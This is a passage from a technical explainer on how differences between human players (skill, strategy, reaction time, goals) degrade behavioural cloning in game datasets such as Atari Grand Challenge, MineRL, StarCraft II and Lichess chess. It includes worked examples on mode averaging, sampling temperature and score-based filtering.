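# How Differences Between Human Players Degrade Behavioural Cloning in Game Datasets

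## What behavioural cloning is and how players differ

Behavioural cloning trains a program to act by imitating a person. The program receives recordings of what the person saw and did, and training adjusts it until it predicts the person's next action well. In video games, this usually means predicting key presses from the picture on the screen. The trained program, called the clone, can then play the game itself and earn a score.

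Clones trained on equal amounts of human play can perform very differently. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) recorded three people playing a scenario of the 1993 shooter Doom in which the player constantly loses health and must find medical kits in a small maze to survive. Each person played 20 one-minute games and reached the highest possible score in all of them. The researchers then trained separate clones on each person's games. The clones' average scores ranged from 4 to 11 depending on whose games they were trained on, while random button presses earn about 3 and the humans earned about 21. The researchers attributed the spread to differences in how the three people played. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and three players is a very small sample.

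### The cloning objective

An observation is what the player sees at one moment, such as an Atari screen shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. An action is what the player does at that moment, including pressing nothing. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources and build armies in real time, an action combines a command, a choice of units and a target. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible actions at about $10^{26}$ per step. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. An episode is one recorded game, from the start to the end or to the point where recording stopped. A two-player StarCraft match yields two episodes, one from each side.

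Cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the action the player took, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The sum runs over every recorded moment of every episode. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gave the action only 0.01, the moment adds 4.6. To play, the program draws an action at random according to the policy's probabilities, which Kanervisto and colleagues found to work better than always taking the likeliest one.

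The formula doesn't include the score or the player's identity, so a blunder counts as much as a brilliant move, whoever made it. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy with the lowest loss gives each action a probability equal to its share of all players' recordings of that observation. If two thirds of the recordings of a screen come from beginners, the clone will act like a beginner at that screen two thirds of the time. This is the basic problem with a pooled clone, meaning one trained on several players' data together.

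### Compounding error, and why a low loss is not good play

The loss measures the clone's predictions in situations that human players reached, but once the clone is playing, its own actions determine which situations it faces. A Doom clone that turns slightly too far may end up facing a wall from an angle that no player recorded, which makes its next prediction unreliable.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) has a short informal argument for how fast this gets worse. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of a game of $H$ steps, and is completely lost after its first error. The first error falls at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is therefore

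$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon H^2$$

as long as $\epsilon H$ is small. With one error per thousand steps, the clone wastes about 5 steps of a 100-step game and about 19 steps of a 200-step game. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. Researchers call this compounding error.

Being completely lost is a pessimistic assumption, since a player who misses one medical kit can look for another, and the damage does not always grow with the square of $H$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. They proved that the damage grows only in proportion to $H$ if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy is one fixed rule for the whole game. For demonstrators whose actions vary, they proved that growth with the square of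 $H$ is unavoidable in general, although growth is again linear when a wrong move does limited harm. In their experiments on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, cloning did not get worse as $H$ grew, but the demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), which are far more uniform than a crowd of people. Errors can grow much faster in robot control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which a small prediction error can grow as fast as $2^H$.

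A pool of human players is a demonstrator whose actions vary, because players press different keys at the same screen in different recordings. This case is arguably harder than the one in Foster and colleagues' theory, where the demonstrator draws each action from a single policy. A human player tends to stick to a plan for the whole game, and a clone trained on the pooled recordings may have no input that shows which plan is under way.

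A low prediction loss is therefore weak evidence of good play. In Kanervisto and colleagues' runs, the loss kept falling long after scores stopped rising. Mathieu and colleagues rank the loss as the easiest measure to compute and the least informative. In their tests, a StarCraft clone without memory won more games than one with a standard memory module, even though the clone without memory had the higher loss. Common actions also affect the loss more than rare ones. In the *StarCraft II* replays of Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), 43% of all actions move the camera, so a network can cut its loss considerably by predicting camera moves well and still attack at the wrong time. A clone may also predict well from a cue that accompanies the action without causing it, a fault known as causal confusion. In pooled data, a clone that predicts weak players' actions perfectly has a very low loss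 but plays weakly because it copies them.

### Three collections of human play

The Atari Grand Challenge dataset came from visitors to a website who played five Atari 2600 games in their browsers for fun. Progress bars compared them to the best human and to a well-known game-playing program. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) released 2,367 episodes, about 45 hours of play, with the screen image, action, reward and running score at each step. Kanervisto and colleagues later worked with a larger version of 4,284 episodes.

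*MineRL* is a dataset of human play in Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering materials and building. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) collected it on a public server where consenting players chose among six tasks and earned in-game currency for completing them. It contains more than 500 hours of play from 1,002 player sessions and records the player's view, inventory, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second.

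The StarCraft II replays come from the game's official online ladder, where people play ranked matches to win and move up the rankings. Blizzard, the game's publisher, releases anonymised replays with the players' commands and ratings and the result of the match. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 800,000 unfiltered matches from players ranging from casual to professional, while Mathieu and colleagues kept about 1.4 million matches from stronger players.

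The ladder rating is the match-making rating, or MMR. It works much like the Elo rating in chess, rising with wins and falling with losses, and runs from roughly 0 to 7000. In Mathieu and colleagues' data, a rating of 3500 puts a player in the top 22%. The 2017 replays had a mean above that, at 3789, so the two collections probably differ in population or scale, and the same rating may not indicate the same skill in both.

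Atari and Doom have no ladder, and their raw scores are not comparable from game to game. Researchers therefore often report a human-normalised score:

$$100\% \times \frac{\text{clone's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play is 0% and the chosen human average is 100%. The worst and best of the Doom clones described at the start score roughly 5% and 44%. A clone that does worse than random presses gets a negative percentage. The percentage depends heavily on which human average is chosen. For Doom, Kanervisto and colleagues used the mean of their recorded players, but for Atari they used the mean of the top 5% of episodes in the Grand Challenge data, which is a much higher standard than the play of a typical visitor to that website.

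### How the recordings differ

Players differ most visibly in skill. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the episodes that Kurin and colleagues kept had scores ranging from 25 to 41,425 points. Minecraft tasks have no such range of points, so Guss and colleagues measured skill by completion time, using the average for players with at least five years' experience as the benchmark for expert play.

Players of equal skill can follow different strategies. One StarCraft player attacks in the first few minutes with a handful of units, while another spends those minutes on workers and mines and attacks later with a large army. Both plans can win. A clone that blends them may attack late with only a few units, which is an example of mode averaging.

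Reaction time affects which observation is paired with which action. When an enemy appears in Doom, the player fires a moment later, so the recording pairs the key press with a later frame than the one that prompted it. At 60 frames a second, a player who reacts in 0.25 seconds is 15 frames late and one who reacts in 0.15 seconds is 9 frames late, so two players with the same intention leave different data. Players also anticipate events, so some actions are recorded before the event they respond to. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, encountered this problem with pilots in a flight simulator and concluded that there is no way of knowing which stimulus a given action responded to.

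Players also differ in what they are trying to do. In MineRL's Survival mode, players set their own goals, so one might build a house while another explores. Guss and colleagues paid people for time played in this mode to avoid steering them towards any goal, so players earned as much for standing still as for mining. In the Atari collection, Kurin and colleagues saved the episode whenever someone closed the browser tab, so the data includes games that players gave up on. They removed games with a final score of zero, which excludes people who opened the page and left, but not those who scored a few points first.

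Recording faults come from the equipment and the processing. The Atari browser emulator sometimes showed absurdly high scores in its first frames, and its picture was offset by a few pixels from the standard research emulator's. Kurin and colleagues corrected both faults. In the 2017 StarCraft work, the simplified camera view covered slightly different ground from the human player's screen, so the data could not fully represent some human actions. Vinyals and colleagues also cut each game into windows of 8 frames, kept only the first action in each, and labelled empty windows as doing nothing. This allows about 180 actions a minute, but professionals often exceed 500 in bursts, so the processing discards most of their actions then, while a slow player's recording fills with idle frames.

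Differences between players are correlated. In StarCraft, players' actions per minute rise roughly with their rating, so restricting a dataset to high ratings also selects for faster players, and probably for different strategies.

### Between players and within one player

Suppose two recordings show the same screen but different actions. If two people made them, and each would act the same way again, the difference is between players, and giving the clone the player's identity as an input would let it reproduce both actions. If one person took both actions, perhaps because their attention lapsed once, the variation is within that player, and identifying the player would not help.

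Early cloning research showed both kinds of variation. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built autopilots from the logs of three people who each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulated aircraft. The project built a separate autopilot for each pilot because, as Bain and Sammut explain, a pilot can hold a steady altitude either by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly tipping the nose up and down. Pooling the logs would have mixed these two methods. Each pilot's logs also contained many spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after inattention. The learning program built decision trees and pruned the branches that rested on little data, which seems to have removed the spurious actions and left an autopilot that flew very smoothly. This "clean-up effect", as Bain and Sammut call it, works when the errors scatter around one consistent way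 of flying, but there is no reason to expect it to reconcile two different ways.

Much of the later work on games does not separate differences between players from differences between one player's games. Kurin and colleagues label their data "novice", "average", "advanced" and "expert", but the labels depend on each episode's final score, not the player's ability. A strong player's episode can therefore be labelled "novice" because they died early. If a clone improves when trained only on high-scoring episodes, the reason may be that the filter removed weaker players or that it removed everyone's bad games, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. The Doom comparison is cleaner in this respect because each clone was trained on one person's data and all the recorded games had the same score.

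MMR describes the player, so filtering by MMR acts mainly on differences between players. Keeping only victories leaves much the same mix of players in the data, because Blizzard's matchmaking pairs people of similar rating, so a weak player wins roughly as often as a strong one.

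## A worked example: two players at one obstacle

A running game has a rock in the middle of the path. A player can pass it on the left or the right, or jump over it. Two people play the game many times, and a clone learns from both sets of recordings. The game is invented to keep the arithmetic short, but the faults it produces also occur with real datasets.

### What a pooled clone learns

Take one situation $s$, such as the view of the rock from ten paces away. The recordings contain $N(s)$ frames of it, and $N_i(s)$ of these come from player $i$. If player $i$ takes action $a$ in a fraction $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of those frames, the pool contains $\sum_i N_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$ frames with that action. Dividing by $N(s)$ gives the action's share of the pool, and so the probability that the clone learns:

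$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s), \qquad w_i(s) = \frac{N_i(s)}{N(s)}$$

The weight $w_i(s)$ is player $i$'s share of the frames recorded in situation $s$, so it changes from place to place. Suppose both players play the same number of games. The strong player gets past the rock in 10 frames, while the weak player bumps into it, backs off and tries again for 40 frames. The weak player then supplies 80% of the frames at the rock, so the clone copies the weak player there four times out of five. Later in the game the strong player has the larger weight, because only the strong player gets that far, but this doesn't help a clone that cannot get past the rock.

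Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use the same formula for language models that learn from many writers. They proved a condition that must hold if a clone of two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, is to outperform both of them by sampling from the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(w_a(s) - w_b(s))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(s)$ is the average reward that demonstrator $a$ earns in situation $s$, and the average runs over the situations in which the clone has to act. In words, each demonstrator must supply more of the data in the situations where they perform better. This is plausible for writers, since lawyers comment on the law more often than other people do. At the rock, however, the weaker player supplies more of the data. If the strong player acts correctly 98% of the time and the weak player 70%, the product there is $0.28 \times (0.2 - 0.8)$, or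 about $-0.17$.

Data preparation also changes the weights. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the moments when a StarCraft player issued a command, so a fast player contributes more training steps per minute than a slow one. Fast players tend to have higher ratings, so this probably shifts the weights towards stronger play. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, found that their online chess games were skewed towards weak players, and they discarded games until each 100-point rating band held roughly the same number. Balancing the games does not balance the frames in each situation, so in the running example the weak player would still supply most of the frames at the rock.

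### Left or right

Now suppose both players are equally good and each supplies half the frames. One steers 30° to the left of the rock and the other 30° to the right. If the game records steering as an angle, a common choice is to make the clone output a single number and penalise the square of its error. For an output of $x$ degrees the average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - 30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 30)^2 = x^2 + 900$$

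This is smallest at $x = 0$, so the best possible clone runs straight into the rock, which neither player ever did. This is a simple case of mode averaging. Unequal shares of the data shift the error without removing it. If 70% of the frames come from the player who goes right, the clone steers 12° to the right and may still clip the rock.

*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated arcade claw machine. The clone receives a picture of some toys and outputs a point at which to grab. A program generated the demonstrations, in which the point always lies on a toy. A clone trained with squared error learns the average of those points, which can lie in the gap between two toys. Predicting a spread as well as an average does not solve this. In the running game, the best-fitting bell curve is still centred on the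 rock, with a standard deviation of 30°, and about 38% of the angles drawn from it fall within 15° of straight ahead. Camera movement in Minecraft is also continuous, so clones of Minecraft players can make the same error.

If the game has separate left and right keys, a clone trained with the logarithmic loss does better. It gives each key a probability of 0.5 and gives nothing to running straight ahead. The difficulty is that it draws again at every step. Suppose that getting past the rock takes five steps in the same direction, and that the view looks the same at all five. Each human succeeds every time because each of them sticks to one side. The clone succeeds only if five independent draws agree, which happens with probability

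$$2 \times 0.5^5 = 6.25\%$$

More data would not help, because 0.5 for each key is already the correct answer to the question the clone was trained on.

The clone often still gets around the rock because its view changes as it moves. A step to the left moves the rock towards the right of the screen. If only the left-going player recorded that view, that player's weight there is 1 and the clone continues left. In general, if the first $n$ steps look alike and the view then shows which direction the clone has taken, it succeeds with probability $2 \times 0.5^n$, which is 100% for one step, 50% for two and 25% for three.

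How much this matters in a real game depends on how soon a choice becomes visible and how much time there is to correct it. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so five frames last a twelfth of a second and the picture may hardly change. Such a brief hesitation rarely kills the player, though, and a clone with enough room ahead will drift until it happens to be clearly on one side. Plans that don't show on the screen are harder for a clone to handle. A StarCraft player who has decided to attack early may spend the first minute building exactly what a more patient opponent builds. A clone with a memory of earlier steps could in principle infer which player it is following. Diffusion models and other mixture policies represent the two options separately at each step, but without such a memory they also sample again at the next step.

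### Turning and jumping

Mixing can also happen within a single step. Suppose the first player turns to go round the rock and never jumps, while the second runs straight at it and jumps. Many clones have a separate output, or head, for each button. Each player supplies half the frames, so the "turn" head learns a probability of 0.5 and the "jump" head also learns 0.5. If the program draws from the two heads independently, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time:

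| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn** | 25% (nobody did this) | 25% (first player) |
| **No turn** | 25% (second player) | 25% (nobody did this) |

Half the sampled actions are ones that neither player made. Pressing neither button sends the character into the rock, and pressing both makes it leap sideways, which may or may not work. Each head predicts the correct probability for its own button, so checking the heads one at a time would not reveal the fault. A clone of just one player would not have this fault if that player always did the same thing, because each head would learn a probability of 0 or 1.

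Kanervisto and colleagues treated buttons as independent in their clones for Doom and six newer PC games. Their Atari clones avoid the problem because one output chooses among all 18 joystick actions. However, covering every combination with a single output soon becomes impractical. The six buttons in their Doom combat scenario already allow 64 combinations, and StarCraft has far too many to list. Pearce and colleagues call the behaviour of clones with independent outputs "uncoordinated".

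The usual cure is to choose the parts of an action in order and to feed each choice into the next, using the identity

$$p(\text{turn}, \text{jump}) = p(\text{turn}) \times p(\text{jump} \mid \text{turn})$$

In the running game, the clone first randomly chooses whether to turn. The probability of jumping then falls to 0 if it turns and rises to 1 if it doesn't. Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft clone chooses the seven parts of each action in the same way, starting with the type of command and ending with a location on the map.

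### Strong and weak players

So far both players have been equally good. Now suppose there is one right action at each step and the players differ only in how often they miss it. Weak players supply 80% of the frames and err 30% of the time, and strong players supply the other 20% and err 2% of the time. By the mixture formula, the clone errs with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 24.4\%$$

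It is therefore right 75.6% of the time at any one step, which is exactly the average of the people it learned from. Over several steps it falls below that average. If ten steps in a row must all be right, the clone succeeds with probability $0.756^{10}$, or 6.1%. A weak player succeeds $0.7^{10}$ of the time, about 2.8%, and a strong player $0.98^{10}$, about 81.7%. Weighted by their share of the frames, the demonstrators succeed

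$$0.8 \times 2.8\% + 0.2 \times 81.7\% = 18.6\%$$

of the time, three times as often as the clone.

The gap arises because a person who plays strongly at step one will still be playing strongly at step ten, and strong players account for nearly all the successes. The clone has an 80% chance of copying a weak player at each step, whatever happened before, so it almost never gets through ten steps without a weak player's mistake. The gap is wider if weak players hold 80% of the frames only because they linger and there are as many strong players as weak ones, since the average person then succeeds about 42% of the time.

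### Outvoting the errors

The same clone can also play better than every player it was trained on, without retraining. The right action is the most probable one at every step, with a probability of 75.6%. If the clone always takes the most probable action instead of drawing at random from its probabilities, it gets all ten steps right every time, while the strong players do so in only 81.7% of attempts. The players' errors are still in the clone's probabilities, but the clone never acts on them.

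The sampling temperature, written $\beta$, is a setting that moves the clone between these two ways of playing. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\beta$ and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the clone learned them, and a temperature near 0 makes the clone in effect always take the most likely action. If the 24.4% of errors are spread evenly over four wrong actions, the clone's results are as follows.

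| Temperature | Right at one step | Right at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.8 | 85.3% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| near 0 | 100% | 100% |

The right action can win the vote without a majority. For example, it wins with 30% of the frames if seven wrong actions have 10% each. Abreu and colleagues tested this by training a language model on statements by simulated experts about invented people and places. Each expert knew the right answer to only 20% of the questions and gave an independently chosen wrong answer to the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always took the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

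The vote fails when players make the same mistake. Suppose the weak players take the same wrong action 70% of the time because it looks tempting. That action then accounts for at least 56% of the frames, and the right one for about 44%. Sampling in these proportions gives the right action about 44% of the time, but always taking the most common action gives the wrong one every time. A low temperature therefore removes errors that differ from player to player but makes errors that most players share more frequent.

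### The evidence from chess

Chess is a good test because players have ratings and billions of their games are available. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to continue the written move lists of games from Lichess, a free chess website. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. These players were weak to middling for the site, where the mean rating was 1525 when McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) described it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. The networks received no ratings or picture of the board, and a network lost the game if it made no legal move in five attempts. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

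At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They lost that advantage at higher temperatures. Since only the temperature differs between these runs of the same network, this is strong evidence that the advantage comes from how actions are chosen, not from extra knowledge gained in training.

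This agrees with two results that Zhang and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* for single decisions. If every demonstrator has the same weight in every situation, a clone that samples at temperature 1 can never beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. A clone that samples at low temperature can beat them all, even with only one demonstrator, if that person's errors are random. We therefore can't tell from the chess result how much of the gain came from players correcting one another and how much from removing each player's own lapses.

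Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and losing through occasional blunders.

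The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these games are less varied, so there are fewer scattered errors to average out. They compared how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The other two networks also stopped at around 1500, so this may instead be the limit for a small network that plays without the board as input.

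McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained an earlier set of chess clones, called Maia. Each of the nine networks was trained on 12 million games by players within one 100-point rating band, and played the move it gave the highest probability. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each clone plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing the weakest clone to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

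Many mistakes remain even when a model combines many players' choices, though. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that move more than a quarter of the time. It could not do this if blunders were random, because there are dozens of legal moves to choose from. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, concluded that players at each level have their own style, including typical errors, and that weak play is not just good play with random blunders added.

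In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2, a later chess clone that takes the player's rating as an input, to collect more than a million positions where weak and stronger players are predicted to move differently. In each position, the move Maia-2 predicts as most likely for the weakest players is a blunder that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, while the move it predicts as most likely for stronger players is the best one available. If these predictions are accurate, a program that pooled moves from mostly weak players and always chose the most common one would blunder in every position. The researchers selected the positions for this property, so the total does not measure how common they are in ordinary games.

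### When drawing at random works better

Mathieu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from low temperature in StarCraft. Their pooled clone won 84% of its games against one of the game's built-in opponents at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.8. A clone trained further on top players' wins went from 90% to 95%. They trained only one network of each kind, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. But two other programs, which added reinforcement learning, improved by 4 and 5 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing. They published no results below 0.8, so it is unclear whether always taking the most likely action would have been better or worse.

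Kanervisto and colleagues' Atari and Doom clones, by contrast, did better when they drew at random. The researchers gave no figures or explanation, but the running game illustrates a possible reason. Suppose that players stand in front of the rock for 20 frames on average before they jump, and that the picture does not change while they wait. "Do nothing" then has 95% of the frames and "jump" has 5%. A clone that always takes the most likely action will stand there forever, while one that draws at random will jump after 20 frames on average, as the players did. A Doom clone that always takes the most likely action can get stuck against a wall in the same way if that action is "move forward", because moving forward leaves the picture unchanged and the clone chooses it again.

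Independent heads can make things worse for a clone that always takes the most likely action. Suppose one Doom player presses forward and attack, a second presses forward and turn, and a third presses turn and attack. Each button is pressed in two thirds of the frames, so the clone presses all three at once, which none of the players did.

Chess avoids the waiting problem because a player has to move every turn and the position changes each time. Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft data probably avoids most of it too. It contains only the moments when a player acted, and the clone predicts the delay before its next action as part of each command, so doing nothing does not compete with the other actions at every frame. In a game recorded frame by frame, even a modest reduction in temperature, to 0.8, cuts the chance of jumping from 5% to about 2.5%, so the clone waits at the rock for an average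 of 41 frames instead of 20.

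## Atari Grand Challenge: keeping only the high-scoring episodes

The most direct remedy for weak play in a dataset is to leave it out of training. Atari suits this because every episode has a final score, and scores in the Atari Grand Challenge vary widely. In Space Invaders, they range from 5 to 3,355 points. Two studies trained programs on all the volunteers' episodes and then on only the highest-scoring ones. Filtering clearly helped in Q\*bert, but the results in the other games are mixed or hard to interpret.

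The collection covers five games. In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. In Ms. Pac-Man the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Video Pinball imitates a pinball table, and Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game with dangerous rooms and few rewards. A low score may come from a bad player or, because the collection includes abandoned games, from a competent player who stopped after a minute.

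### The first test

Kurin and colleagues trained one program on all the episodes of a game and others on only the top 50%, 25% and 5% by score. The table shows the results for four of the games. Kanervisto and colleagues measured the random scores separately, so small differences between those and the trained programs' scores mean little.

| Game | Random play | All episodes | High-scoring episodes |
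|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 163 | 146 | 545 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173 | 250 | 418 |
| Space Invaders | 159 | below random | below random |
| Video Pinball | 22,622 | below random | below random |

Filtering nearly quadrupled the Q\*bert score and raised the Ms. Pac-Man score by two thirds. Both remained far below the best volunteers' scores, which were 41,425 in Q\*bert and 29,311 in Ms. Pac-Man. In Space Invaders and Video Pinball, the program scored worse than random button presses even with the strictest filter.

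These programs were not clones in the strict sense. Kurin and colleagues used deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method that combines imitation with learning from the game's rewards. Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward that the program can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The method adds a penalty that pushes the human's action to the top of the ranking:

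$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(s,a_H)$$

Here $a_H$ is the human's action, and $m(a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other. The penalty is zero only when the value of the human's action exceeds that of every alternative by at least the margin. If the margin is 0.8, the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 1.5, the penalty is $(1.5 + 0.8) - 2.0 = 0.3$.

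This method handles disagreement between players differently from a clone trained with the logarithmic loss. If 70% of players go left at some screen and 30% go right, the average penalty is smallest when the value of going left exceeds the value of going right by the full margin. A program that takes the highest-valued action will then always follow the majority and go left, much as a clone does at a very low sampling temperature. It can therefore get stuck in places where most players were waiting.

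The Q-learning part also uses the rewards, so the program can in principle learn from a low-scoring episode which moves to avoid, whereas a plain clone copies those moves. The 2017 results are therefore weak evidence of how much filtering helps behavioural cloning. We also can't determine from them whether the failure in Space Invaders came from the recordings or the learning method.

### The rerun with plain cloning

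Kanervisto and colleagues repeated the experiment with behavioural cloning on the larger release of 4,284 episodes. They trained three clones, each from a different random starting point, on each of three sets: all the episodes, the top 50% and the top 5%. They tested each clone at three late stages of training, with 100 games per test, which averages out much of the luck in the results.

Q\*bert again showed the clearest gain, rising from barely above random with all the data to over 20% of the human score with the top 5% of episodes. On this scale, 20% is about 4,800 points, roughly nine times what the 2017 Q-learning programs achieved. The two studies used different releases of the dataset, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large probably means the 2017 programs learned badly from usable recordings.

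Kanervisto and colleagues don't explain why Q\*bert benefited so much. One possible reason is that a single wrong hop can cost a life, so a clone that copies beginners even occasionally will soon fall off the pyramid. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze walls block many wrong moves, and a wrong turn is often harmless unless a ghost is close.

The Ms. Pac-Man clones stayed under 5% of the human score, and the differences between subsets were too small to distinguish from chance. The Video Pinball clones never scored as high as random play, which earns about two thirds of the 34,880 points that the top 5% of human episodes averaged. Much of a Video Pinball score may therefore be luck, in which case filtering by score would do little to select for skill.

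The clones did better in Montezuma's Revenge, at over 20% of the human score, and the best one was trained on the top 5% of episodes. The "top 50%" subset contains 931 of the 1,196 episodes, or 78%. The game awards points in a few large amounts, so many episodes probably ended on the same score, and a cut-off at a common score keeps every tied episode. This subset still has 86% of the original frames, so training on it barely tests the effect of filtering.

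Kanervisto and colleagues also trained clones on only the best one, two or three episodes of each game. With two Ms. Pac-Man episodes, the clone scored 515, against 774 with all 667. With two Space Invaders episodes, it scored 193, against 190 with all 905. In Q\*bert, however, the score dropped sharply with anything smaller than the top 5% of episodes. The researchers concluded that even a very small amount of high-quality data can produce a comparatively good clone.

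The Space Invaders figures only weakly support this conclusion. Random play scores 159 in that game and the human average is 1,776, and both clones covered only about 2% of the gap. The clone trained on two episodes matched the one trained on 905 because neither had learned much. The Ms. Pac-Man result is more impressive. The small clone beat random play by 342 points and the large one by 601, so 1% of the frames gave more than half of the improvement. The large clone still scored far below the human average of 12,903.

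### What else changes with the filter

Filtering by score raises the average quality of play, but it also changes the data in other ways. The episode and frame counts that Kanervisto and colleagues give for each subset show how different the top 5% is in these other respects.

| Game | Episodes, all | Episodes, top 5% | Frames per episode, all | Frames per episode, top 5% | Top 5%'s share of all frames |
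|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 1,136 | 57 | 2,931 | 10,775 | 18% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,196 | 92 | 3,866 | 7,032 | 14% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 667 | 34 | 4,241 | 10,649 | 13% |
| Space Invaders | 905 | 46 | 4,426 | 9,182 | 11% |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 19 | 6,192 | 11,797 | 10% |

The high-scoring episodes are 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as the average. At 60 frames a second, a typical Q\*bert episode lasts 49 seconds and one from the top 5% lasts three minutes. This is partly because good players survive longer, but the final score also depends on how long someone chose to play. If two people play equally well, scoring points at the same rate, but one closes the tab after a minute, the filter may discard that person's episode and keep the other's.

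Longer episodes also give strong players more weight late in the game than at the start, as in the rock example. Every Q\*bert episode includes the opening seconds, so the top 5% of episodes supply only about 5% of the frames there, compared with 18% of the frames overall. Filtering raises their share of the opening frames to 100%, and the clone has to survive the opening first. This probably explains much of the gain in Q\*bert, which also has the widest gap in episode length.

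Keeping only the high-scoring episodes may also remove useful frames. Strong players rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. When a clone makes a mistake that these players avoided, it may have no example to copy. Weaker players' episodes show more of these situations, though not always a good response to them.

The Q\*bert clone improved even though the filter discarded 82% of the frames, a loss that would normally make a clone worse. However, the filtered dataset may also contain fewer people. The 57 best Q\*bert episodes come from at most 57 players, and perhaps from a handful of enthusiasts who played many times. Kanervisto and colleagues don't report the number. Fewer players would have fewer conflicting habits, which could help the clone even if those players were no better than the rest.

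The number of passes through the data also differed between subsets. Kanervisto and colleagues trained on the top 5% for ten passes, but on the full dataset and the top 50% for five. Kurin and colleagues gave every subset the same one million updates, so the program trained on each frame of a small subset far more often. In the 2020 runs this probably mattered little, because scores hardly rose after the first 10–50% of training.

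The standard check for these problems is to train on a random subset of the same size, which neither study did. Size could mean the number of episodes or the number of frames. The best 57 Q\*bert episodes contain 614,000 frames, while 57 random episodes contain only about 167,000, so matching the frames would take about 210 random episodes. A thorough test would include both versions, along with a random sample of the long episodes to separate skill from playing time.

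A control clone trained on randomly chosen episodes would be unlikely to overturn the Q\*bert result. It would be trained on mostly short, low-scoring games and would have to score thousands of points, when the clone trained on all the episodes barely beats random play. The control matters much more for the tiny datasets. If a clone trained on two random Ms. Pac-Man episodes also scored around 500, the right conclusion would be that the clone learns the basics from almost any play and that the quality of the two best episodes is irrelevant.

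Research on robots gives another reason to include this check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compared several ways of choosing demonstrations, including random choice, on tasks whose datasets included quality grades. The method that selected the best-graded demonstrations did not always produce the most successful robots, so demonstrations that people judge better are not always better to train on.

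### Recordings from stronger players

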